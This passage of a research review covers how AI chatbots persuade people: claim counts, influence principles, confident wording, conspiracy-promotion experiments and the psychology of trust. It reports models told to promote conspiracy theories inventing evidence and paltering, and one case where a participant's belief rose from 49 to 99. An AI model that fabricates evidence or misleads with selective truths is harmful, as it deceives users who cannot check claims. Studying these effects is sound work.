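The most persuasive models became less accurate when the researchers told them to use facts. Under that prompt, 62% of claims from the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. For GPT-4.5, the share fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The reward model lowered the accuracy of open models by 2 percentage points. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was also 12.5 percentage points less accurate than its predecessor, though much more persuasive.

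Inaccurate claims add up in a long conversation. In the conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues expected to be most persuasive, the AI made an average of 22 claims, about 30% of which were inaccurate. That is six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one in the average conversation they tested.

The UK AI Security Institute suggests that models may run out of reliable facts as they add more claims, and then use less reliable ones. If so, the inaccuracy is a by-product of making many claims and doesn't itself make the arguments more persuasive. Consistent with this, a large Llama model became no more persuasive when Hackenburg and colleagues told it to make up information. But its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test of whether made-up information persuades people.

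The trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy isn't inevitable. Open models that imitated successful conversations became about 5 percentage points more accurate without becoming less persuasive. In the 2026 experiments, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, though others were far less accurate.

### Appeals to experts, crowds and feelings

Counting a model's claims doesn't measure how it words them. *Mind What You Ask For* (Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2025) examined how 12 models worded arguments on controversial subjects such as abortion, the death penalty and climate change. The researchers asked the models for emotional arguments, rational arguments, or just arguments that would change someone's mind.

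Four researchers read 517 emotional and rational responses, looking for six principles of influence described by the psychologist Robert Cialdini. They counted a principle as present when at least three of the researchers agreed. A response could contain several principles. The examples in the table are invented.

| Principle | Why it can persuade | Example | Share of responses |
|---|---|---|---|
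| Social proof | People follow what many others do | "Most cities with a bridge this old have closed it to cars." | 59% |
| Authority | People trust experts | "Structural engineers recommend closing it." | 45.6% |
| Commitment and consistency | People like to act in line with what they have said or done | "You said you wanted safer streets, and this will give you them." | 41.8% |
| Liking | People agree more readily with those they like or resemble | "I love that bridge as much as you do." | 27.1% |
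| Scarcity | People hurry when something is limited | "The grant for the work runs out in June." | 8.3% |
| Reciprocity | People feel they should return favours | "The council repaired your street, so give its plan a chance." | 1.9% |

When asked for rational arguments, AI models mostly appealed to authority and social proof. When asked for emotional ones, they used more social proof, commitment, liking and scarcity. Many of these appeals are also factual claims. For example, the statement that most cities have closed their old bridges is an appeal to social proof that a fact-checker could check. A high claim count may therefore partly reflect appeals to experts and majorities.

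Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues also used Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program that calculates what percentage of a text's words belong to categories such as anger, certainty or insight. Emotional prompts produced more emotional words, as expected, but also more words in most of the categories the researchers had chosen as signs of reasoning. The researchers interpret this as evidence that an emotional request can still produce complex rational arguments.

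That conclusion is hard to draw from word counts, because a sentence can contain several words about thinking without making an argument, as in "Think how you would feel if you knew your child wasn't safe." Words about causes, which are closer to actual reasoning, were more common under the rational or plain prompts for most of the models.

The study's main limit is that it didn't measure whether these texts changed readers' beliefs. It shows which appeals the models tend to use, but a model could use social proof in most of its answers without persuading anyone that way. Hackenburg and colleagues tested something similar by telling chatbots to show that other people agreed, and this worked less well than telling them to use facts.

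In *I understand your perspective*, Dönmez and Falenska (2025) had three older models reply to posts on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. They compared the replies with human comments that had changed the poster's mind. Nearly all the AI replies expressed trust in the other person, often with a phrase like the one in the title. They were less likely than the human comments to share knowledge.

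Even so, crowdworkers who compared 100 pairs of replies judged the AI's reply more likely to change the poster's mind in 83 of them. This could mean that warmth persuades as well as information does. But the crowdworkers were guessing what would persuade someone else, whereas the successful human comments had actually changed the poster's mind. In the 2026 experiments, where people reported their own opinions, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well.

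### Words of certainty

Confident language is another possible explanation for AI's success. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) tested persuasion with a quiz that had right and wrong answers. Quiz takers chose between two answers to each of ten questions while chatting with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money for persuading them. A random draw decided whether the persuader argued for the right answer or the wrong one.

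Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders. The gap was larger for wrong answers, which quiz takers chose 45.7% of the time when Claude argued for them and 35.4% when humans did. People got 70% of the questions right when they took the quiz alone and 55% when Claude argued for the wrong answers.

Liu and colleagues then counted three kinds of words in the chats. Hedges, such as "maybe", express doubt. Boosters, such as "deeply", strengthen a statement, and maximizers, such as "completely", push it to the extreme. Claude used more maximizers than the humans did, and quiz takers were more likely to go along with persuaders who used them. Statistically, maximizers accounted for about 1.4 points of Claude's 8-point lead, while hedges and boosters accounted for none of it.

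Liu and colleagues are right to be cautious about this result. A word count treats "completely certain" and "not completely certain" alike. DeepSeek V3, the model in their second experiment, used maximizers more often than Claude but was less persuasive overall. Claude also wrote about 70 words per question, compared with 14 for the humans. The extra length contributed an estimated 4.8 points, more than three times the estimate for maximizers, although it was too uncertain to rule out zero.

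In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that confident words explained the AI's lead. The AI used fewer maximizers, boosters and hedges than the human persuaders, and controlling for all three did not reduce its advantage. The two studies may disagree because their tasks differed. A partner's certainty is a useful clue to whether they know the answer to a quiz question, but a much poorer guide to whether a city should close a bridge. For political persuasion, the 2026 result is the better evidence because it comes from conversations about policy and covers more models.

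An AI's style may also become less persuasive as people get used to it. Claude began the quiz about 13 points more persuasive than the humans, but its lead shrank by about a point with each question, mainly because people grew more resistant when it argued for wrong answers. Liu and colleagues found more repeated rhetorical patterns in the AI chats than in the human ones, and suspect that people began to recognise the patterns as tactics.

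### Persuasion in everyday chats

Chatbots use some of the same techniques when nobody has asked them to persuade. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) simulated 6,000 conversations between a model playing the user and one of five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The conversations began with questions from Reddit about marketing, politics, mental health and general knowledge. All but three of the 7,657 chatbot replies they analysed from ordinary conversations contained at least one persuasion technique.

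That figure is less alarming than it sounds, because the study's list of 40 techniques includes encouraging someone and giving logical reasons, and almost any helpful answer does at least one of these. The comparison with people is more informative. Logical appeals appeared in 68.9% of the chatbots' replies but in only 22.6% of popular Reddit comments on the same questions. The Reddit users relied more on negative emotions and personal experience. The chatbots offered encouragement in 53% of replies to mental health questions, compared with 20% of replies overall.

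When Poungpeth and colleagues told the models to be persuasive, logical appeals rose to 77%, while replies that invited the user to reflect on the question fell from about 21% to under 4%. An ordinary chatbot and a persuasive one may therefore offer similar kinds of reasons, but the persuasive one gives people less encouragement to think for themselves. The exact percentages are uncertain because another AI model labelled the techniques and the users were simulated, so real users might get different replies.

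## Do AI-made falsehoods persuade as well as the truth?

When people are undecided, a chatbot can be about as persuasive arguing for a false belief as arguing against it. The truth does better when people are already sure of the right answer, or when the model uses only accurate claims. People are also much less willing to publicly post a falsehood than a correction. Nearly all the evidence on conversations comes from what people said they believed a few minutes after chatting, so it can't show how long a false belief lasts.

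### Why the truth might win, and why it might not

Strong arguments persuade people more than weak ones, and a true claim usually has more and better evidence behind it. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* that this could favour the truth, because language models can produce arguments for any position at almost no cost. Both sides will then have plenty of arguments, and the side with the better ones should persuade more people.

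The opposite expectation rests on how little a listener can check during a conversation, where an invented statistic looks just like a real one. A liar arguing for closing an old bridge can make up accident figures more alarming than any an honest person could cite. If chatbots persuade by making many factual claims, and the claims work whether or not they are true, then falsehoods should persuade as well as the truth or better.

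### Articles, images and video

Early research tested the simpler question of whether AI-written propaganda could persuade anyone. For *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), Goldstein, Chao and colleagues surveyed 8,221 Americans in December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT's release. They took six articles from covert campaigns that investigators had traced to Iran or Russia, and had GPT-3 write new ones on the same topics. For each topic, they gave GPT-3 a sentence or two containing the original's main point, plus three unrelated propaganda articles as a guide to style. One main point was that Saudi Arabia had committed to help pay for the US–Mexico border wall.

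Among people who had not read an article on a topic, 24.4% agreed with its main point, compared with 43.5% of those who read GPT-3's version and 47.4% of those who read the original. Two of GPT-3's 18 articles did not make the intended point. Without those two, agreement with GPT-3's articles was 45.6%, too close to agreement with the originals to tell apart. When a person improved the prompts and picked the best article on each topic, agreement reached 52.7%.

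GPT-3 was a weak model by later standards, so the experiment mattered mainly as a warning. It showed that a machine could nearly match human propagandists, but it didn't test whether either would have been more persuasive when telling the truth, because it included no accurate articles for comparison. Some of the six claims were also debatable rather than false.

By 2026, the International Panel on the Information Environment, a scientific body based in Switzerland, had combined 60 effect estimates from 24 randomised trials with 33,801 participants in total, according to the Social Science Research Council's *New Synthesis Report*. Two of the Panel's scientists, Valenzuela and Herasimenka (2026), report in *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods* that people found AI-written falsehoods more credible in recent studies than in older ones, and often more credible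 than accurate information. They also report that people grew more suspicious of AI-made images and video over the same period.

Fake video can still fool people. In March 2026, a former French ambassador to Israel shared an AI-made clip of missiles hitting Tel Aviv. But people have learned to look for extra fingers and other visual mistakes, and a false paragraph contains no similar giveaways.

The trends are less certain than the totals make them look, because studies from different years used different materials and participants. Many of the trials also measured how credible a text seemed, and someone can find a text credible without changing their mind. Most trials took place in the United States or Western Europe, and most tested fixed passages of text. Valenzuela and Herasimenka think the review may therefore understate the danger, since chatbots seem to persuade better than fixed text.

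The same review found that short explanations or reminders about AI errors, given before people see misinformation, lower its credibility by 0.17 to 0.43 standard deviations, or about 4 to 11 points on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25. Labels had much less consistent effects.

### Arguing for and against a conspiracy theory

Costello and colleagues tested the two expectations in four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, explained why they partly believed and partly doubted it, and rated their belief from 0 to 100. Only people who answered between 25 and 75 could continue. The researchers randomly assigned them to a chatbot that argued either for the theory or against it. Starting with undecided people left belief room to rise or fall, and it avoided comparing committed believers with committed sceptics, who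 differ in many other ways.

An AI fact-checker with web search rated 91% of the theories false, 2% true, and the rest in between.

The first experiment, with 1,092 people, used a version of GPT-4o that researchers had retrained to remove nearly all its safeguards. Whichever side it argued, it was told to make the strongest case it could and allowed to invent evidence. Belief in the theory rose by 13.6 points when the model promoted it and fell by 12.1 points when the model debunked it. The difference in size between the two effects is small enough to be chance.

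These figures are changes from before the conversation to after it, because the experiments had no control group. Costello and colleagues relied instead on earlier studies in which people who chatted about something unrelated hardly changed their belief. That is reasonable for showing that both kinds of argument work, but not for ranking them. If belief would have risen by one point without any argument, debunking would have been slightly more effective.

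Debunking was also more likely to change beliefs by a large amount, which the averages hide. It moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, compared with 7% for promotion. Promotion more often persuaded people that the theory might have some truth to it, while debunking led a smaller number to drop it almost entirely. The same pattern appeared in the fourth experiment, and it is some evidence that the truth has an advantage in changing minds completely.

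People liked the chatbot that promoted falsehoods better than the one that debunked them. They rated its arguments as stronger (4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.8), found it more collaborative, and said it told them more that they had not heard before. Trust in AI rose in both groups, but slightly more in the group that was misled. People may have preferred the misleading chatbot partly because its invented evidence was bound to be new to them, and because it was agreeing with something they already half believed.

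### From 49 to 99 to 10

The second experiment repeated the first with 814 people and the ordinary GPT-4o, with OpenAI's safeguards in place. The safeguards made almost no difference. The model tried to promote the theory in 97% of the conversations where it was told to, and belief rose by 11.9 points. Debunking lowered belief by 12.9 points.

One participant in this experiment was unsure about chemtrails, the theory that the white trails behind aircraft are chemicals released on purpose. The participant's version was that the government used them to control behaviour, and they rated their belief at 49. GPT-4o endorsed the theory with made-up evidence, and the participant's replies grew bolder, going from a tentative remark that the trails seemed to affect "more than behavior" to a call to stand up to people in power. By the end of the conversation, they rated their belief at 99.

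The researchers then disclosed that the AI might have used false information. The participant next talked to a second copy of GPT-4o, which had the full transcript and instructions to rebut every false claim in it. It explained, among other things, that the trails are contrails, which are condensed water vapour. The participant's belief fell to 10, far below where it had started.

Most conversations were much less dramatic, and a rise of 50 points is about four times the average. Annoyance at having been fooled may also have affected the person's final answer. Still, the model was a standard commercial one, and the only special step was instructing it to argue for the theory and make things up if necessary.

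### When people already know the answer

Undecided people may be the easiest to mislead, because they have little knowledge to test a false claim against. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, using questions that have right answers. In four experiments, people answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and said how confident they were. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually GPT-4.5 or GPT-5, that was instructed to argue for a particular answer, right or wrong.

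Jones and colleagues pooled 677 conversations in which the model disagreed with the person and the person could not tell from its earlier record whether it was right. The model persuaded people 81% of the time when it argued for the truth and 71% of the time when it argued for a falsehood. Nearly all of this gap came from people who were confident in their answer. The researchers estimate that the gap was about 1 percentage point among people who were 50% confident and 17 points among those who were 90% confident.

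The reason is that confidence made people harder to persuade, and much more so when they were right than when they were wrong. As confidence rose from 50% to 90%, the model's estimated success at talking people out of a right answer fell from 82% to 60%, while its success at talking them out of a wrong answer fell only from 83% to 77%. This fits well with the conspiracy experiments, which included only people in the middle of the scale, where Jones and colleagues would expect the truth to have hardly any advantage.

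This is limited comfort, though, because people were at least 90% confident in only about a fifth of their answers, and 45% of those answers were wrong. People also tend to ask chatbots about things they don't know.

Some falsehoods are hard for a model to defend. One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would be half as big as on day 10. The answer is day 9. When GPT-4.5 had to argue for day 5, it conceded more than half the time. Across all the questions, models conceded in 8% of the conversations where they were arguing for a falsehood, and in only one of the 1,467 where they were arguing for the truth. When the adviser stated an answer with no discussion, people were no more likely to accept true answers than false ones. Conversation therefore seems to give people a chance to notice that something is wrong.

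In a quiz that Liu and colleagues ran, with money for correct answers, Claude was nearly as persuasive when it was wrong as when it was right, measured against people who took the quiz alone. Claude raised the share of people choosing its answer by about 19 percentage points when that answer was right and by about 16 when it was wrong. People chose Claude's answer 88.6% of the time when it was right, almost twice as often as when it was wrong, but this gap is mostly due to people getting most of the questions right without any help.

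The truth looks much stronger by another fair measure, the share of wrong answers corrected compared with the share of right answers overturned. Only 30% of answers were wrong to begin with, and Claude's true arguments corrected more than half of those. Its false arguments overturned less than a quarter of the right ones. The difference is probably because many people who were right knew why.

Better persuaders may also depend less on the truth. In the last experiment by Jones and colleagues, human advisers succeeded 65% of the time when arguing for the truth and 33% when arguing for a falsehood. GPT-5's success rates were 78% and 63%. Its smaller drop could be due to chance, but it is worrying. The humans did worst when arguing for something they thought was false, and GPT-5 seemed to have much less difficulty with this.

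### Telling the model to be truthful

In their third experiment, with 818 people, Costello and colleagues removed GPT-4o's permission to invent evidence and added a truth constraint, an instruction to persuade using only accurate and truthful arguments. Debunking lowered belief by 11 points, about as much as before, but promotion raised it by only 4.55 points, compared with 11.9 in the second experiment.

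In the second experiment, the truth constraint cut the share of false claims from 22.8% to 5.9% when the model argued for a theory. When it was debunking, 4% to 5% of its claims were false in both experiments. A chatbot can argue against a false theory without making much up, so the constraint hardly limited the model when it was debunking.

Promotion became weaker in two ways. In about 15% of conversations, the model failed to argue for the theory, often because it began listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. In the rest, the model argued for the theory, but with only 64% of its earlier effect. Costello and colleagues attribute the 7-point drop in promotion's effect mainly to the model's failure to argue for the theory. Their figures suggest a more even split, with that failure accounting for roughly 3 points and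 weaker arguments for roughly 4.

The exact size of the reduction is uncertain. The researchers did not preregister the third experiment, and they recruited participants for each experiment separately. Those in the third were 11 years younger on average than those in the second, but debunking worked equally well on both groups, so the younger group was not simply harder to persuade. A more important limit is that the researchers compared a model allowed to lie with one told to be truthful. Someone who just asks a chatbot to argue for a theory gives neither instruction, and the result would probably fall between the two.

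### Misleading with true statements

Belief in mostly false theories went up even with the truth constraint. Costello and colleagues attribute this to paltering, which means misleading someone with statements that are each true. Someone can do this by mentioning only the suggestive facts, leaving out the context that explains them, or putting two true statements side by side so that they seem connected.

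Suppose, for example, that a town has 10,000 people, of whom 9,500 have had a vaccine. During an outbreak, 19 vaccinated people and 10 unvaccinated people go to hospital. A chatbot could say that about two-thirds of the patients had been vaccinated, and a fact-checker would have to mark the claim as correct, but many readers would conclude from it that the vaccine doesn't work. In fact, only 0.2% of vaccinated people went to hospital (19 of 9,500), compared with 2% of unvaccinated people (10 of 500), so the vaccinated were one-tenth as likely to end up there.

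The accuracy of each claim is therefore a poor guide to the accuracy of the conclusion. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, promoting a theory still raised belief in it by 11.5 points in the second experiment and 5.1 in the third. Those conversations may have been about more plausible theories, so accuracy may still have mattered. Some of the rise may also have been reasonable. Governments have sometimes run secret programmes, and someone who learns of one for the first time has some reason to take a similar theory more seriously.

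Models seem to palter mostly when they can't lie. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, where the advisers were free to say anything, only 1.4% of 3,563 conversations contained misleading statements without any false ones. The rate may also have been low because questions with a single right answer leave less room for paltering than a conspiracy theory does. When two of the researchers labelled a sample of conversations by hand, they agreed less about which statements were misleading than about anything else. If trained readers with the right answer in front of them struggle to spot paltering, ordinary users and automated monitors probably will too.

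### A model that mostly refused

The fourth experiment tested four of the most advanced models available at the time on 1,272 people. As in the first two experiments, the instructions allowed the models to invent evidence. The table shows the results when the researchers told the models to promote a theory.

| Model | Conversations in which it tried to | False claims | Change in belief (points) |
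|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.4% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5% of these conversations and openly refused in another 15.6%. People who talked to it believed the theory less afterward, although it had been instructed to make them believe it more. It behaved as if it had a truth constraint, which shows that a capable model can have one without a special prompt. OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o had not resisted in this way.

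The other three models debunked theories about as well as they promoted them. Claude lowered belief by 17.1 points, Grok by 18.5 and Gemini by 25.3. Lying more did not make them more persuasive, since Claude raised belief more than Gemini did with less than half Gemini's share of false claims. With only three models, many other differences between them could explain this. But it fits the idea that claims persuade because they look like evidence, and that whether they are true matters little to someone who can't check them.

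### Corrections and public posts

Everyone who had talked to a promoting chatbot received the same kind of correction as the chemtrails participant. The correction lowered belief by 19.2 points in the first experiment, to 5.8 points below where people had started, and by 15.4 points in the second, to 3.2 points below. The false beliefs were evidently easy to correct, at least within a few minutes of forming.

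The correction came under unusually favorable conditions, though. Participants received it immediately, from a source with access to the false claims they had heard, and after the researchers had admitted that the first chatbot might have deceived them. Few people misled outside an experiment will get such a correction. The researchers also could not measure how long the false beliefs would have lasted, because they could not ethically send participants home still believing the falsehoods.

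The fourth experiment also tested whether people would pass on what they had come to believe. Before and after the conversation, participants wrote a social media post about their theory and said how likely they would be to share it. After debunking, the proportion who would post in favour of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion who would post against it rose by 22.2. Promotion had far less effect. Claude and Grok raised the proportion who would post in favour by a little under 9 points and Gemini by about 4, and all three increases could be due to chance.

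A failure to change beliefs doesn't explain this, because promotion by those three models moved people's beliefs about as far as debunking did. Debunking made people less willing to post in favour of a theory even when it had not lowered their belief in it. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful in public because sharing something false can damage their reputation. If so, false beliefs may spread less easily from chatbot users to their friends than from chatbots to users.

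However, the posts were imaginary, so nobody had to face a reply. Earlier studies found that people's stated willingness to share is a fairly good guide to what they actually share, but those studies did not test people who had just spent ten minutes with a persuasive chatbot. The experiments also included only people with doubts, who have a reason to hesitate before posting. Committed believers might be much more willing to share a chatbot's new evidence.

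## Why do people believe what an AI tells them?

People tend to believe a chatbot when its claims sound plausible and nothing in the conversation makes them suspicious. Most theories that could explain this come from pre-chatbot research on adverts, speeches and everyday lies, and researchers have tested only some of them with AI. There is fair evidence that a friendly, human-like style makes people more trusting, but rather less evidence that people believe a chatbot because they see machines as experts.

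### Careful and shallow thinking

The psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo argued that persuasion can take two routes. On the central route, people think about the arguments, so strong ones persuade them more than weak ones. On the peripheral route, they rely on cues such as the speaker's expertise. In *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) gave students a message they were likely to disagree with. Its arguments were either strong or weak, and its source had either high or low expertise. Students who expected the issue to affect them responded mainly to the quality of the arguments, while the others responded mainly to the source's expertise.

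People need both motivation and ability to take the central route. In an example from *A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002), someone buying a house has more reason to think hard than someone buying detergent. But a motivated buyer who lacks the time or knowledge to judge the arguments will still rely on cues.

One cue that can persuade people is the number of arguments. *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion* (Wood, Kallgren and Priesler, 1985) describes an experiment in which people who seemed to be thinking shallowly agreed more when given nine arguments than when given three. A chatbot that makes dozens of claims in a few minutes could persuade people in the same way. To test this, researchers would have to vary both the number of claims and how carefully people think about them, which the large political experiments did not do.

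In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) tested how people respond to AI advice on everyday dilemmas between helping themselves and helping others. In one study, the model gave good reasons, absurd reasons or no reasons for its recommendation. Good reasons were no more persuasive than none, while absurd ones may have been less persuasive. In another study, the model first gave either sensible or off-topic advice, which made no difference to how persuasive it was afterwards. Landes and colleagues conclude that people accept each piece of advice if it seems good enough, which is mostly shallow thinking but gives some protection against obvious nonsense.

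The result may not carry over to politics, where telling chatbots to give more facts made them more persuasive. People facing an everyday dilemma probably know the main reasons already, so hearing them adds little, whereas few people know the accident figures for an old bridge. Still, political persuasion doesn't seem to require deep thought either. Argyle and colleagues designed their interactive messages to make people engage more with the argument, but the messages had no clear advantage.

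### Assuming that others tell the truth

According to truth-default theory, developed by the communication researcher Timothy Levine, people assume that others are honest until something makes them suspicious, such as a contradiction or an obvious motive to lie. This usually works well because most of what people tell each other is honest, but it also means that people miss many lies.

A chatbot gives people few of the usual reasons for suspicion. It doesn't get nervous, and it has no obvious motive to lie about subjects such as chemtrails or the date of a battle. If people assume it is honest, as they usually do with other people, they will accept its false claims along with its true ones.

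*Eroding the Truth-Default* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) reports a study of how people judge AI-generated news. The 154 participants read short news items in four languages, some written by people and others by language models, and gave 918 ratings. They rated how legitimate each item seemed and whether they thought a human or a machine had written it. On average, neither rating differed significantly between human-written and AI-written items.

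GPT-4's items seemed the most human. They scored 0.20 on a scale from 0 (definitely human) to 1 (definitely machine), while the averages for the other six models ranged from 0.44 to 0.58. People who said they were familiar with fake news were better at judging who had written an item (a correlation of 0.35) and whether it was legitimate (0.29). Familiarity accounts for about 12% of the variation in how accurately people judged who wrote an item. Political views had almost no connection with accuracy on either judgment.

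Loth and colleagues suggest that fluent AI text may be eroding the truth default, but their study did not test this. It asked people whether news items were fake, which makes them suspicious, so it can't show what they would have believed otherwise. Each person also gave only about six ratings, and most of the models were old or small. Items from GPT-4o seemed much more machine-like than those from the older GPT-4, but this may just reflect which items people happened to see. The study is better evidence that people struggle to recognise AI-written news than that they believe it by default.

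### Smooth and familiar claims

People are more likely to believe a statement that is easy to process, whether because it is clearly worded or because they have heard it before. Psychologists call the effect of repetition the illusory truth effect. *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* (Maynard, 2026) cites research showing that ease of processing influences people even when they know better or have been warned. For example, someone who knows that the Pacific is the largest ocean might find the claim that the Atlantic is the largest a little more believable the second time they hear it.

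Maynard argues that fluency used to be a useful clue, because a person usually has to understand a complicated subject to speak about it clearly. But a language model writes false sentences as smoothly as true ones. Maynard calls such features "honest non-signals". The model really is fluent, but its fluency is weak evidence that it is right.

Fluency may make AI-written text more believable, but the evidence for this effect comes from other media. Maynard suggests testing the hypothesis by adding hesitation and expressions of doubt to AI-written text. Loth and colleagues say GPT-4's text is hard to recognise because it is fluent, but they did not measure how fluent any of the texts were.

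There is also little direct evidence on repetition by chatbots. In the eight-week experiment with hidden persuasion, the effect didn't clearly grow from week to week. But that experiment measured opinions about a policy, while the illusory truth effect concerns belief in a particular statement after hearing it again.

### Machines as neutral experts

Some people trust what a machine tells them because they assume machines are objective and accurate. The media researcher S. Shyam Sundar calls this mental shortcut the machine heuristic. If this heuristic explained most of AI's persuasive power, people should find the same words more persuasive when they think a machine wrote them.

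Two studies found that AI-written messages were equally persuasive whether people thought they came from an AI or a human. ScienceUpFirst's *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* summarises an experiment with nearly 1,000 people, in which conversations with an AI weakened belief in conspiracy theories whether or not people thought they were talking to a human. Landes and colleagues gave people AI-written moral advice and told them it came from either an AI or a human philosopher. People rated the human as more trustworthy but were equally likely to follow the advice.

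People also have more specific views about machines than the heuristic implies. *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons* (McVerry, 2026) reports a study in which 291 people in the United States saw headlines supposedly fact-checked by either an AI or a human. They considered AI good at spotting warning signs in the wording, and humans better at comparing evidence from several sources.

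The idea that people see AI as neutral has somewhat more support. In the first two experiments by Costello and colleagues, people rated the chatbot that promoted a conspiracy theory about as unbiased as the one that debunked it, even though the researchers had told both to argue for one side. But the experiments did not include a human for comparison, so they don't show whether people would have rated a human stranger the same way.

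### A chatbot that talks like a person

People also hold negative beliefs about machines, for instance that they are mechanical, can't make subjective judgments and can't detect emotions. A chatbot that talks like a person might gain trust by making people forget these beliefs.

Liao and Sundar tested this in *Chat but Verify* (2026), an experiment with 477 people. According to McVerry's *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (2026), the participants thought they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each chose one question from a list, received a false answer and rated how credible it was. One false answer was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer.

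The researchers assigned each person to either a more or a less conversational chatbot, and to one of four ways of checking its answer:

- The first group had no way to check.
- The second saw a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect.
- The third had to click a verification button before continuing.
- The fourth could click the button if they wanted to.

With two styles of chatbot and four ways of checking, there were eight groups of about 60 people.

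People trusted the false advice more when the chatbot was more conversational. Liao and Sundar's analysis suggests that the conversational style increased trust by suppressing negative beliefs about machines. This explanation is less certain than the effect, because the researchers could assign people a chatbot style but not a belief about machines.

The warning icon did not reduce trust. Only people who clicked the button found the information less credible, and nearly half of those given a choice clicked it. People who choose to check may already be more sceptical, so the group that had to click is the fairer test. Because every answer was false, it is unclear from this experiment whether checking helps people tell true answers from false ones or just makes them doubt everything.

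Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, found a similar effect from friendliness. They had 199 people answer six multiple-choice questions with help from a chatbot that got three wrong. Some people saw its answers in a neutral style, while others saw the same answers with emojis, emotional words and the opening "Amazing question!"

The chatbot's friendly style roughly doubled the odds that someone would agree with a wrong answer, so a person who would otherwise agree half the time would agree about two-thirds of the time. The estimated effect on agreement with right answers was almost as large, although it narrowly missed statistical significance. Friendliness therefore probably makes people more willing to agree with a chatbot in general, rather than worse at noticing mistakes.

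### Hearing what one already suspects

People tend to favour evidence that fits what they already believe (confirmation bias). This could make them less likely to check what a chatbot says when it agrees with them, as sycophantic chatbots often do. Maynard cites research in which people sometimes preferred a well-written flattering answer to a correct one. People are usually wary of flatterers who want something from them, but a chatbot has no obvious motive.

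The conspiracy experiments only partly support this idea. In the first two, people liked the chatbot more when it supported their suspicions than when it debunked them, but it was no more persuasive. When Costello and colleagues pooled all four experiments and kept only the conversations in which the model followed its instructions, the debunking chatbot got slightly better ratings overall.

Chatbots have also won over many people who initially opposed a policy, which would be surprising if people mainly accepted what they already believed. Confirmation bias may matter more outside experiments, where people choose their own questions. Someone who suspects a vaccine is dangerous may ask only for evidence of its dangers.

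### Not noticing the persuasion

The marketing researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed in 1994 that people learn over time what persuaders want and which tactics they use. When people recognise an attempt to persuade them, they become more critical. A customer who knows that a car dealer works on commission, for example, may give less weight to the dealer's praise for the most expensive model.

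Maynard suggests that a chatbot may not put users on guard because it seems to be there to help. It has no obvious stake in what they believe, although the company or campaign behind it may have one.

However, people can be persuaded even when they recognise the attempt. Participants in the election experiments changed their views even though they knew that the AI would try to persuade them. The small effect in the eight-week experiment suggests that hiding the attempt didn't make AI especially persuasive. But the chatbot that hid its intent may have argued less forcefully than an open one, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hiding the intent. Experience with the tactics may help people resist persuasion more than knowing the intent does, and could explain why Claude's lead over humans shrank during Liu and colleagues' quiz.

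### Who is most easily moved

Costello and colleagues pooled their four conspiracy experiments to find out which people changed their beliefs most. They used a causal forest, a machine-learning method that searches many characteristics for those that predict a larger or smaller effect. Promoting a conspiracy theory rather than debunking it would leave belief an estimated 17.5 points higher among the quarter of people who were hardest to persuade, and 39.1 points higher among the quarter who were easiest.

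Attitudes to AI best predicted how easily people were persuaded. People who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, by 5.4 points for each standard deviation of trust. Frequent users of AI were harder to persuade, by 4.2 points, and more educated people were slightly harder, by 1.6 points. Women were somewhat easier to persuade than men, but mainly when the chatbot was debunking a theory. Politics, religiosity, race and age showed no reliable link with persuasion.

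The results for trust and use are surprising together because Yazan and colleagues found that people who use chatbots more also tend to trust them more. One possible explanation is that heavier users have seen more of AI's mistakes than lighter users who trust it equally. These are only associations, so they don't show that using AI more would make someone harder to mislead.

Trust also has benefits. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people who trusted chatbots did better when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong. People who distrusted every answer would be protected from false claims but would also miss out on true ones.

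The experiments found no link with politics, which contradicts the popular idea that one political side is much more gullible. But they included only people who were undecided about a theory. Committed believers might differ more by party, especially on theories about politicians.

Maynard speculates that sophisticated users may be more vulnerable because they use AI more, trust their own judgment and are good at finding reasons for what they believe. But Costello and colleagues found that more educated people and more frequent users were slightly more resistant. Feeling knowledgeable may still be risky, since people in Yazan and colleagues' experiment who said they were familiar with a question's topic were more likely to accept a wrong answer. Participants who knew more about AI and chatbots did better when the chatbot was wrong.

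### The case that people are hard to fool

In 2010, the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber and his colleagues challenged the view, common to many of these theories, that people are easy to mislead. They proposed that people have epistemic vigilance, a set of mental processes for finding reasons to doubt a message as they take it in. People consider whether the speaker is competent, means well and has been right before, and whether the message makes sense and fits what they know.

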